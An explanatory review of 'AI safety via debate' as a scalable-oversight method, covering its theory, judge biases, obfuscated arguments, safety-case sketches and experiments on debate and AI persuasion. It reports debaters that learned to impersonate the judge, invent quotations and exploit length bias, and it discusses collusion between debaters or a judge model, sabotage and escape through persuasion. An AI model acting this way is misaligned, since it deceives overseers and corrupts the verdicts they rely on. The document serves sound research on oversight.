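Irving and colleagues call the two debaters Alice and Bob. Both receive the same question and state an answer. They may give the same answer, so the rules don't force either of them to defend a falsehood. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge picks a winner. One debater's gain is the other's loss. After training, the city can ask a debater for its answer and skip the debate.

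In the earlier dispute over the marsh, the official might have felt ready to decide on hearing that the marsh was cheaper, before learning that the city did not own it. A debate should therefore continue until one debater expects that nothing more it could say would change the judge's mind. Even then, the debate follows a single line of argument, and most of the arguments about marshes and embankments never come up. But if both debaters always choose their best reply, that line is evidence of how the others would have ended, much as one game between two Go players is evidence of which is stronger.

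Both debaters earn reward by swaying the judge, so the verdict is not an independent label. Debate needs the truthful side to have the advantage when both sides try as hard as they can. The central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, would give the truthful side that advantage, but Irving and colleagues say the claim has to be tested in each setting.

### What the theorem proves

The theoretical case for debate replaces the human judge with a program, H, that runs quickly but can answer only fairly simple questions. Adding debaters lets the same program settle harder ones:

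H(q): the judge answers question q alone.

∃x H(q, x): Alice supplies a solution x, and the judge checks it.

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y): Alice's solution has to survive every reply y that Bob could make.

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …): the two keep alternating.

If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, a perfectly played debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. These include counting problems too long for the judge to work through and finding the best move in many board games.

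One of the paper's examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. She has to say how many lie in each half of the range, and answers four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. The second figure is wrong, so Bob picks that half. Alice divides it into one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob picks the second group. After two more divisions, Alice is claiming that 15 is prime. The judge only has to check some additions and whether 15 is prime. For a range of about a million numbers, 20 divisions would be enough.

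The proof works because Alice cannot make H accept 15 as a prime. The debaters' statements are inputs to H, and no input can change the program. The theorem therefore assumes a fixed standard of judgment. Irving and colleagues describe its judges as "limited but free of error," so the debaters have no judging errors to find. The theorem also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues present the result as an analogy and leave it to experiments to show whether people can serve as judges.

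Their own small experiment suggests that debaters can find and exploit a fixed judge's existing weaknesses. Two debaters revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier trained beforehand, and one of them argued for the wrong digit. When the pixels were chosen at random, the classifier's mistakes were fairly scattered, but the successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9.

### Biased judges and persuasive debaters

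Irving and colleagues' first worry about human judges is *belief bias*, the tendency to assess an argument by whether its conclusion fits one's existing beliefs. Suppose the official is sure that the old river wall is sound. Alice agrees, and Bob's rebuttal depends on a survey that both debaters accept but the official does not trust. The official may side with Alice whatever Bob says. Recent experiments on judges have had mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) is encouraging about people, while *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) is not.

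Irving and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote among several randomly chosen judges. If each of five judges is wrong 20 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 6 percent of the time. If all five make the same errors, the error rate stays at 20 percent. Independence is especially doubtful in debate because all five judges read the same arguments, which Alice has learned to fit to beliefs that judges share. Irving and colleagues also suggest selecting or training better judges, changing their instructions, and avoiding questions that people judge badly, though avoiding those questions requires knowing which ones they are.

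The paper also predicts that strong debaters will try to influence belief bias itself. This would help if the bias is easier to reduce than to increase, and do harm otherwise. Debate then has no fixed standard, because the debaters compete over how the judge reasons as well as over the facts.

A more extreme worry is that a capable AI could persuade a person to do something dangerous through text alone. Irving and colleagues think that a single short sentence is unlikely to do this. If the rules keep statements short, an attack would take several turns, and Bob could win by exposing it. This answer assumes that Bob recognizes the attack, gains nothing by joining it, and can still appeal to a judge whose standard is intact. If Alice has already convinced the judge that only liars warn of manipulation, Bob's warning will count against him. Developers might notice early successful attacks, for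 instance if the first speaker starts winning every debate. But they would get no such warning if the first successful attack let the AI escape their control.

Training an AI to be as convincing as possible might also train it to deceive. If both debaters were rewarded when both were honest, they could agree on a consistent lie and share the reward, because the judge has no independent test of honesty. Irving and colleagues therefore keep the game strictly competitive. They would also tell judges that a debater loses if one flaw is exposed, even if its other points are good. This rule only works if judges apply it, and Irving and colleagues concede that a judge might go on believing an emotionally powerful point after the debater who made it had been caught misleading them elsewhere.

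Irving and colleagues compare these demands with those of amplification. Debate assumes that, with a human judge, lying is harder than arguing against a lie. Basic amplification assumes that lying is harder than questioning a lie when a human both asks the questions and judges the answers. The difference matters when a lie is hard to question, since an official may never think to ask who owns the marsh, while Bob has a reason to bring it up. Amplification could gain the same advantage by training an AI to ask questions that expose inconsistencies, in which case the official would hear from an AI with a stake in the outcome, as in debate.

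### Mistaken priors and manipulated judges

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, study a simplified game in which the debaters can only reveal true facts. The judge starts with a probability for each possible state of the world and updates these probabilities correctly on each revealed fact, but ignores the debaters' reasons for choosing that fact. The correct answer wins if each debater can reveal as many facts as the question depends on, but with one fact fewer, the result can be as wrong as possible.

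Suppose all ten of a city's pumps work, and the debate is about whether they do. The official gives each pump an even chance of working, and each debater can report on three. Alice shows that three pumps work, and Bob talks about something else. The official now puts the chance that the other seven all work at 1 in 128, so Bob wins by arguing that at least one is broken. Nobody has lied, and the official has handled each fact correctly. Bob wins because the true answer takes more statements to support than the false one.

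Kovařík and Carey model a biased judge as one who updates correctly but starts with the wrong probabilities. They leave open how badly debate fails with such a judge. Their formula for independent pieces of evidence suggests that more evidence can often correct this kind of bias. Suppose the judge starts at odds of 99 to 1 against the truth, and each exchange on balance triples the odds in its favor. After five exchanges, the odds are 243 to 99 for the truth. If the judge instead updated in the wrong direction, each further exchange would make the verdict less accurate.

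The model does not cover manipulation. Kovařík and Carey mention debaters who find a "bug" in the human judge, or who use bribery or threats. A threat could work even if the debater could not carry it out, as long as the judge believed it. The judge could hold a second debate about whether the first was fair, but that might be even harder to judge. A more practical check is to rerun the debate with the speaking order reversed. If the result changes a lot, the debate is probably not a reliable guide to the truth.

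### Allowing for a fraction of wrong answers

In 2025 Irving proposed a version of debate for judges who make systematic mistakes. He treats debate as a shortcut through a much longer process that would put a great many questions to a person. The proposal assumes that the person is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of those questions, though nobody knows which. If μ is the distribution from which the questions come, then

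Pr_{x∼μ}(the person is wrong about x) ≤ ε

Alice argues that a claim is true, and Bob tries to refute it. Bob also chooses a rule R that marks some questions, within the same limit:

Pr_{x∼μ}(R marks x) ≤ ε

Bob may replace the person's answer to any marked question with any other answer. If Alice's case for a false claim depends on the person's mistakes, Bob can mark those questions and correct the answers. But he can also replace correct answers with wrong ones. If both have unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if some argument for her claim holds up under every set of errors as large as the set of questions Bob can mark.

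Suppose μ covers 10,000 questions equally and ε is 1 percent, so Bob can overwrite 100 answers. A true claim that depends on one soil reading will fail, because Bob can overwrite that reading. A claim that needs only a majority of 1,000 readings will survive if 900 support it, because 800 still do after Bob overwrites 100. The protocol thus gives up many true claims to protect against false ones. The loss could be severe if μ covers every question officials are ever asked, since all the questions about one embankment might make up less than 1 percent of the total, and Bob could then overwrite all of them.

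A rule covering every possible question would be too long to write down, so Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate begins. Developers ask Cliff whether to mark a given question, and reset it each time so that its answers cannot depend on how the debate is going. They test Cliff on random questions from μ to check that it does not mark too many. But Cliff may have to work out in advance which of a huge number of questions matter.

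It is also unclear whether μ should cover the natural questions that people ordinarily face or the ones that trained debaters end up asking. Suppose the official is wrong about 100 of 10,000 natural questions, an error rate of 1 percent. If the debaters steer every query to those 100, they face a judge who is always wrong. Irving concludes that a low error rate on natural questions does not make debate safe.

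The choice of μ also determines what Bob's corrections can achieve. If the limit applies to the questions asked in debates, Bob can correct 1 percent of a set in which every answer is wrong. If it applies to natural questions, Bob could in principle correct all 100, but he could also overwrite 100 correct answers that a true claim depends on. Developers can observe which questions the debaters ask, but they may have no good description of the natural ones. ε is also hard to measure without an answer key. Irving suggests checking some verdicts against those of larger, more expert teams. Another option is to raise ε until debate stops being useful for the work at hand, then lower it a little.

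### When neither debater can find the flaw

Even a perfect judge cannot help if one debater knows that the other's argument is wrong but cannot say where. Barnes and Christiano reported this problem in *Debate update* (2020), based on debates between people about physics questions, and called it the *obfuscated arguments problem*. A dishonest debater could build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could find.

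Suppose Alice and Bob are debating whether a very large number is prime, and it is actually the product of two large primes. A fast test shows that it is not prime, but no known method for ordinary computers finds its factors in a reasonable time. Alice claims that it is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges and asserts that each range contains none. One of these assertions is false. Both debaters know that Alice is wrong, but Bob would have to find a factor to show which assertion is false, so he can only guess. In this example the judge might accept the fast test as proof, but Barnes and Christiano found no comparable solution for the physics debates.

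In their recipe for such an argument, the debater chooses a subclaim that should be true if the main answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the main answer is wrong. The debater then argues for that subclaim by choosing another in the same way, and so on. After many rounds, the argument probably rests on several false statements that sound like honest ones. A random step will almost always be correct, whereas in an honest argument it always will be, so the judge would have to check a great many steps to notice the difference.

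Writing out every step for the judge would avoid the problem, but *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an AI may reach a conclusion by a short computation whose human-checkable version is too long to produce. The central claim is therefore about the debaters as well as the judge, because a lie can be harder to refute than to tell even when the judge cannot be manipulated.

### Paying one debater for honest uncertainty

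*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the game so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, divides a claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability of each. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the process repeats on that subclaim. In each round, Alice earns reward by correctly predicting how Bob's new estimates will conflict with the previous one. In the last round, a human judgment replaces Bob's new estimates.

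Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 90 percent chance of being true. If Alice picks a true one, as is likely, Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If Alice hides the flaw again among ten smaller claims, the error shrinks to about 1 point. Alice gains little because Bob can doubt each claim by a reasonable amount without knowing where the flaw is.

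Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a dishonest Alice cannot profit on average against a suitable Bob with comparable computing power. They prove only that such a Bob exists, and training might not find it. The bound on Bob's computation grows roughly eightfold with each extra subclaim per round, so Alice can offer only a few subclaims per round.

An honest Alice can win, provided that Alice can answer all the subclaims and the argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if an error probability of at most ε in each subclaim changes the conclusion with a probability of at most ρ · ε. The paper's example is a drug that two-thirds of studies support. To overturn the majority, a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong, which gives a ρ of 4. A proof with ten steps that must all be correct has a ρ of 10. Over five rounds, a useful training signal takes on the order of 4^5 = 1,024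 debates in the first case and 10^5 = 100,000 in the second. (An error in how an earlier version defined stability affected the main theorem, and the version of July 2026 corrects it.)

If only unstable arguments are available, the protocol rejects them, even when the claim is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving mathematical steps to proof-checking software and using debate for conclusions that draw on many pieces of evidence. To assess such conclusions, the judge would need to know whether the evidence is independent. Bowkis and colleagues extend their objection about correlated evidence to debate.

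The human now judges only one narrow question at the end, so rhetoric has less influence. But the theorem assumes that judgment is correct, and Alice chooses the question. Suppose the officials acting as judges tend to accept any claim worded optimistically and reject any claim worded gloomily. Bob has to estimate the probability of a claim before seeing how Alice will divide it. If his estimate is low, Alice can steer towards a final question with optimistic wording, and if it is high, towards one with gloomy wording. Either way, the judge's answer makes Bob look wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error among the problems they have not solved.

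Two later results improve the mathematics but still depend on the person's answers. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, give a better protocol for the same class of problems and prove that no other protocol can beat it if protocols can only ask people questions and use their answers. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) drops the second debater because it may be unrealistic to assume that the debaters are equally able and that one of them is truthful. One of its methods applies when the result would stay the same even if a small fraction of the answers were wrong. Even without an opponent, then, we still need to know how many mistakes the person makes on the questions actually asked.

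### Human judgment in a safety case

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. Theirs, written mostly at the UK AI Security Institute, concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. The developer would have to defend four claims:

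1. The agent has learned to play the debate game well.
2. Playing well means giving mostly correct answers.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate low after deployment.
4. The remaining errors are too few to cause a disaster.

A model trained to imitate human judges would decide most debates, so the second claim requires limits on both the human judges' systematic errors and the model's errors in imitating them. To check the human judges, Buhl and colleagues propose trial debates in fields such as mathematics, where the right answer is known, though people may do worse where it is not. They also don't know what level of error would be low enough. The imitation could fail if the judge model deliberately misrepresented human judgment, perhaps in collusion with the agent, which would remove the opposition that debate relies on.

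The sketch treats each remaining error as if the agent had chosen it to do the most damage, rather than assuming that errors are harmless or randomly placed. Its argument relies on errors being too few for sabotage. Suppose sabotage takes 20 bad actions and the agent takes 1,000 before its environment is reset. An error rate of 1 percent would produce about 10 bad actions, but a rate of 5 percent would produce about 50, more than enough. The error rate therefore has to be low on the questions that reach the judges in debates, and a low rate on ordinary questions would not establish that.

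Buhl and colleagues limit the agent to research questions that involve no value judgments, which removes the most obvious way for it to shift the judges' standard. They still expect reasoning failures and cognitive biases. Irving, a co-author, has noted elsewhere that people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes, which makes them worse judges of AI-written safety research. One possible remedy is to let debaters block claims that people are likely to get wrong.

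A second copy of the system would talk to the developers directly to help them plan research. The sketch does not cover this copy, which would need a separate argument that rules out persuasion and blackmail. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case to secure, and they do not consider the overall argument strong with current techniques.

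## Experiments on how debate changes judges' verdicts

To test whether debate favors the truth, researchers use questions whose answers they know but the judge does not. In most of these experiments, judges are more accurate after a debate than after hearing one AI argue alone. But judges also respond to style, and debaters that train against a judge learn to exploit this.

### Four rhetorical techniques in a detective story

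In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, researchers at Brown University measured how style affects human judges. The judges read debates about four short detective stories with known solutions, but did not read the stories themselves. In each debate, one AI accused the real culprit and another accused the innocent character whom readers of the story had suspected most. Each AI had three turns, in which it described the scene, argued its case and answered the other AI.

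The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments and rebuttals to use one of four techniques:

- *anchoring*, which keeps tying the argument back to facts from the opening speech;
- *verbosity*, which uses more words and adds one more supporting reason;
- *fallacies*, such as a straw man or a false dilemma;
- *jargon*, which makes the same points in legal or technical language.

They applied each technique to the true side in some debates and to the false side in others. Each of the four stories had one plain debate and two versions of every combination of technique and side, for a total of 4 × (1 + 4 × 2 × 2) = 68 debates. The analysis covered 369 people, who each judged one debate and earned a 50-cent bonus if they picked the debater who had accused the real culprit.

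On average, the techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The estimates for individual techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity. None of these was statistically significant on its own, which is unsurprising with about 75 judges per technique.

The 8.6 points come from a comparison between the two sides. The first speaker won 66.9 percent of judges' votes when using a technique and 49.7 percent when the second speaker used one. The statistical model splits this gap of about 17 points into two equal shifts, one in each direction. But in the plain debates, 70.8 percent of judges chose the first speaker, so techniques seem to have helped only the second speaker. Only 72 people judged plain debates, and chance could explain this pattern, but the data do not show that a technique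 helps both sides equally.

The researchers also screened the debates before any person saw them. They kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the side using the technique and moved none away, and otherwise generated it again. So the average piece of jargon would probably have a smaller effect than the jargon in the study. But training also favors whatever has already swayed a judge, so the screened debates may be a fair guide to what a trained debater would write.

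The design probably made the techniques more effective because it gave the opponent no chance to object to them. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches and left the other side's unchanged, so the opponent was still answering the original version. Debate normally relies on Bob to tell the judge when Alice is padding a weak case.

Without help, only about 30 percent of judges correctly identified which side had used a technique, and they chose that side less often than the other judges did (48 percent against 63). This did not make them more accurate, probably because half the techniques supported the true accusation and they discounted those too. Judges who said they were familiar with a technique chose the side that used it as often as other judges did.

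Even in the plain debates, which did not use the techniques, judges did no better than chance. Based on the published counts, they found the culprit about 51 percent of the time. They were right 75 percent of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 32 percent when it spoke second. The researchers interpret this as an advantage for the first speaker. But they kept the same speaking order within each story, so the two stories in which the truthful side spoke first may have been easier.

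### What such a shift would do in training

Suppose the honest debater wins 70 percent of plain debates, and a technique raises the win rate of whoever uses it by 8.6 percentage points. The honest debater's win rate falls to 61.4 percent if only the dishonest debater uses the technique, rises to 78.6 percent if only the honest debater does, and stays at 70 percent if both do and the effects cancel out.

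The liar loses on average in all of these cases. Even a shift of 14.2 points, the top of the confidence interval, would leave the honest debater winning 55.8 percent of the time. But each debater wins more often by using the technique, whatever the other does, so training rewards both for influencing the judge.

A liar who uses the rhetorical technique against an honest opponent who speaks plainly wins 38.6 percent of the time. Since both debaters may give the same answer, the liar could instead switch to the honest answer, speak plainly, and win about half the time. Training would then favor plain honesty over lying with rhetoric, and honesty with rhetoric over both.

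This result depends on truth winning 70 percent of plain debates. If truth wins only 51 percent, as in the detective stories, a liar who alone uses the technique wins 57.6 percent. The result also assumes that the technique helps both sides equally, but only the liar can invent evidence. The 8.6-point effect is an average over four stories, and trained debaters could get a larger one by seeking out the arguments on which a technique works best.

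### Hidden stories and certified quotations

In 2022, Parrish and colleagues ran the first debate experiments with human judges, in which people argued for one or two turns about hard reading-comprehension questions. According to Brown-Cohen and Kenton, the debates did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy.

Julian Michael and six co-authors had more success in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about the work, the debaters had read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the judge could not see, and they could show the judge certified quotations from it. The researchers compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single expert argues for an assigned answer that has a 50 percent chance of being right. Consultancy stands in for ordinary RLHF, where the judge hears only from the system under evaluation. Judges did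 better with debate than with consultancy when skilled people argued, but not when GPT-4 did.

In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between AI systems also helped judges who could not see the text. Making the debaters more persuasive improved the results further.

When judges can't read the source text, debaters can help by quoting it. Quotes are certified against the text, so a dishonest debater can't invent a line, and if they quote a misleading one, the opponent can quote the line after it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage. This suggests that some of the gain came from finding evidence rather than from better checking of arguments.

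The judges in the detective experiment could not see the stories either, yet the debates barely helped them. One difference is that they had no certified quotations. The researchers told the debaters to stick to the facts, but the judges could not tell a fact from a slanted summary of it. The judges also could not ask questions, and the innocent suspect was a deliberately tempting choice.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael then trained a language model to win such debates by having it argue against copies of itself. This improved the judge's accuracy, whereas an earlier attempt to train debaters had not significantly done so. The judge was an AI that, again, could not see the stories the questions came from. So training debaters to win does not always make verdicts worse, at least when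 the judge needs evidence that the debaters have.

### Judges who start with the wrong belief

Michael and his co-authors noted that their judges began with no strong opinion, so the experiment did not test belief bias. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones. The participants judged claims such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. They gave a first answer, questioned either two AI debaters or one AI consultant over three rounds, and answered again. The AI systems had to cite the reference sources they were given.

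Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 percent. Consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for a randomly assigned answer, left accuracy almost unchanged, at 61.4 percent before and 60.0 percent after, because large changes in both directions nearly cancelled out. About half of the judges who started with the right answer gave it up when the consultant argued for the wrong one, and about three-quarters of those who started with the wrong answer changed their minds when the consultant argued for the right one.

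Judges with mainstream views abandoned a correct answer in 22.9 percent of consultancy sessions, compared with 8.6 percent of debates. Skeptical judges improved under both methods, and debate's 4.7-point advantage for them could be due to chance.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports a similar comparison on ten little-known topics in science and technology. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft never existed. Each judge read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The debaters had no source text that the judge lacked. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after debate. In a separate group, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent after consultancy, a difference well within chance.

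The gain from debate is encouraging, but the debate group started at 41 percent accuracy and the consultancy group at about 50. Judges in the debate group could have reached 50 percent just by dropping a false belief and guessing. After the debates, they still got more than 40 percent of verdicts wrong. Combining several judges in a weighted vote worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent.

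The researchers also asked some judges about a related claim that the debate had not covered. Accuracy on those claims rose from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, but the increase was not statistically significant. A debate may therefore correct a judge on the point under discussion but leave the broader misconception in place. An official who judges a series of flood plans could then make the same mistake on the next plan.

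Both experiments measured verdicts on factual claims, so neither shows whether debate can change a judge's values.

### Judges who can see the whole problem

When the judge and the debaters have the same information, debate can help only by improving how the judge uses it. Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested this with AI judges in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), on tasks that included mathematics, coding and logic. Debate did better than consultancy, but when the judge had the same information as the debaters, it did not consistently beat asking the judge to answer the question directly.

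In experiments by Elasky and colleagues, a strong model proposed an answer to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In three of the five pairs of strong and weak models they tested, debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy, mostly because the judge stopped accepting wrong answers. In the other two, it made no difference.

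In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two unsuccessful pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked the answer much less often once the critic had spoken, taking the critic's word instead. Because both differences appeared in the same two pairs, we can't tell from this experiment which matters more, and five pairs are too few to establish a rule. But the explanation is plausible for human judges too, since a person who takes the critic's word has heard another opinion without checking the answer.

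Judges also have less to gain from debate, and more correct answers to lose, when they already know most of the answers. The weaker AI models in *Humans Correct Their Judgments* often knew the answers. In tests where researchers did not first give them a false belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8 to 90.4 percent after debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though the fall was not quite significant.

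### Debaters that argue against their own beliefs

In most of these experiments, one side defends a false answer because the researchers assigned it. The debater may believe that answer, in which case defending it is not lying. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tried to separate defending a false answer from lying. They asked four models about moral dilemmas and other contested questions, repeating and rewording each question, and kept the 145 that every model answered consistently. The models then argued both for and against their own positions before an AI judge.

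All four debaters were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. The researchers take this as support for debate's central claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Another possible explanation is that the judge shared the debaters' moral views, as models with similar training might. The side they believed in would then win even if it was no easier to defend. This would fit with the judge choosing the same side of a question in about 85 percent of repeated debates, whoever argued it. When another AI compared single arguments without seeing the debates, it rated those that went against the debater's beliefs as clearer and more relevant.

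The models could also choose a side after reading a description of a judge who disagreed with them. They often dropped their own position and took the judge's. This is a problem for a version of debate in which both debaters choose their answers. If both adopt the official's view of the marsh, nobody will argue for the other view.

### Debaters trained against an AI judge

The most direct evidence about training comes from Brown-Cohen, Kenton and their colleagues at Google DeepMind, who trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems. The model wrote a solution in the role of Alice, then criticized it in the role of Bob, using at most 150 words. A weaker model, acting as the judge, then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favor, and Bob's was the remaining share. The researchers kept the judge unchanged throughout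 and used the true answers only to measure the results.

When Alice trained without Bob, she learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90 percent of her solutions did this. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With Bob in the game, the judge went on distinguishing right answers from wrong ones for much longer, and Alice's accuracy leveled off instead of falling. It peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 without Bob and 77.3 when the researchers rewarded her for matching the true answers. Debate thus closed about 45 percent of the gap:

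(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

The larger benefit may be that her accuracy did not fall. Without an answer key, developers cannot tell when accuracy starts to drop, so they do not know when to stop training.

Bob learned to manipulate the judge as well. In early runs without a word limit, he wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate because the judge favored length. A word limit solved this problem, but it also prevents Bob from fully explaining a subtle error. The researchers now expect debaters to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain them. Some versions of Bob's instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, but he learned in training to attack them because he got no reward for agreeing. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing most of its reasoning, Bob invented quotations and wrote in capitals. Certified quotations like those in the hidden-story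 experiments would have blocked the invented ones.

Letting Alice reply made the weakened judge more reliable, even though she also wrote in capitals and made accusations. This resembles the illustration in which both sides use a technique and its effects partly cancel. Brown-Cohen and Kenton can tolerate some of this behavior because they discard Bob after training and keep only Alice's first answer. They care whether the verdicts reward correct solutions.

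In another test, the researchers rewarded Bob for telling the truth. Bob learned fairly well to recognize which solutions were correct, but improved only slowly at the much harder task of convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from, or that its verdict was too hard to change.

An AI model judged all of these debates. The experiment shows that an opponent can protect an unchanging judge from some of the mistakes that a model would otherwise learn to exploit during training. A human judge would notice Alice impersonating the judge and, unlike the AI judge, could learn to ignore capitals after seeing them a few times. But people get tired, and their standard may shift over months of debates. The experiment could not detect such a shift because its judge did not change.

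Judging was also easier than it would be for the city, because a mathematics problem has one correct answer and the validity of each step doesn't depend on who reads it. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect an AI judge to find it much harder to separate sound reasoning from persuasion on questions that involve value judgments, such as which district the city should protect first.

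## How far AI can move people's opinions and decisions

Researchers have also tested AI persuasion outside debates. They have AI systems talk with members of the public about politics, conspiracy theories or science questions, then measure what those people think or do. Someone who comes to support a policy after such a conversation may have learned about its costs, started to care about different things, or just gone along with the AI. Only a change in what people care about would break the fixed-standard assumption, but an overseer who just goes along with the AI can still put a bad verdict into the training data.

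### Debate champions and canvassers against AI

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes and rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

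Compared with the control group, the AI moved opinions by about 13 points. Ordinary online workers moved them by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and the 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. The debaters did worse than the AI even though they had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. After 43 of them practiced against the AI and saw what it would have said in their place, they still trailed it by about four points.

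In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the average donation was 21 pence higher among those who talked to the AI and 7 pence higher among those who talked to canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizable effects on behavior. But Hackenburg and colleagues note that an AI's effects on opinions and on actions can be uncorrelated, so a shift on an opinion scale is a poor guide to how much an official's decisions would change.

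### Many claims, true or false

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. These limits cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants' sense that the other party had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false.

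A flood plan with 37 supporting claims might therefore impress the official more than a plan with 12, even if many of the 37 are wrong. The official could check a few of the claims, but that would take longer than reading them.

An earlier set of experiments came closer to reward modeling. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 76,977 people. They used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model that predicts how much a reply will change someone's belief. At each turn, the AI drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to change belief the most. This made openly available models 2.3 points more persuasive on average, and raised one small model from about 6 points to 9. Commercial models, which had already been extensively trained, gained only about 0.6 points.

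The training and prompting methods that made the AI more persuasive generally also made its claims less accurate. The reward did not favor true claims over false ones. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point, which suggests that an AI would not need to know much about an overseer to be persuasive.

### What changes when people change their minds

Most of this evidence suggests that people changed their beliefs about facts. In the 2025 experiments, an AI told to supply facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an AI told only to be as persuasive as possible. *Just the Facts* (2026) similarly reports that the AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories much less when it had to argue without evidence or reasoned counterarguments.

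In the 2025 experiments, the AI was less persuasive when it used moral reframing than when it followed the basic instruction. Moral reframing presents a policy in terms of values the listener already holds. The result doesn't show that values are hard to change, because moral reframing doesn't try to change them. An opinion scale also can't separate beliefs from values.

Follow-up surveys suggest that the AI changed some people's opinions rather than just getting them to go along with it. In the 2025 study, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect remained one month after a conversation with GPT-4o. In the 2026 study, the researchers contacted 2,782 people again after five to ten months. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Someone who had only been polite to the AI would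 probably have gone back to their old opinion completely. But most of the change faded, which fits half-remembered facts better than a lasting change in values.

Because AI's persuasive effects fade, they may not lastingly change the overseer's standard, but the fading does little to protect the training data. An official who approves a plan on Monday and has doubts by Friday has already supplied the verdict used for training.

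### Eight weeks of covert argument

An AI might weaken an overseer's standard over months, so a single conversation may be the wrong test. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied slower influence in 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

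Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the political danger, because a chatbot cannot force anyone to sit through an argument.

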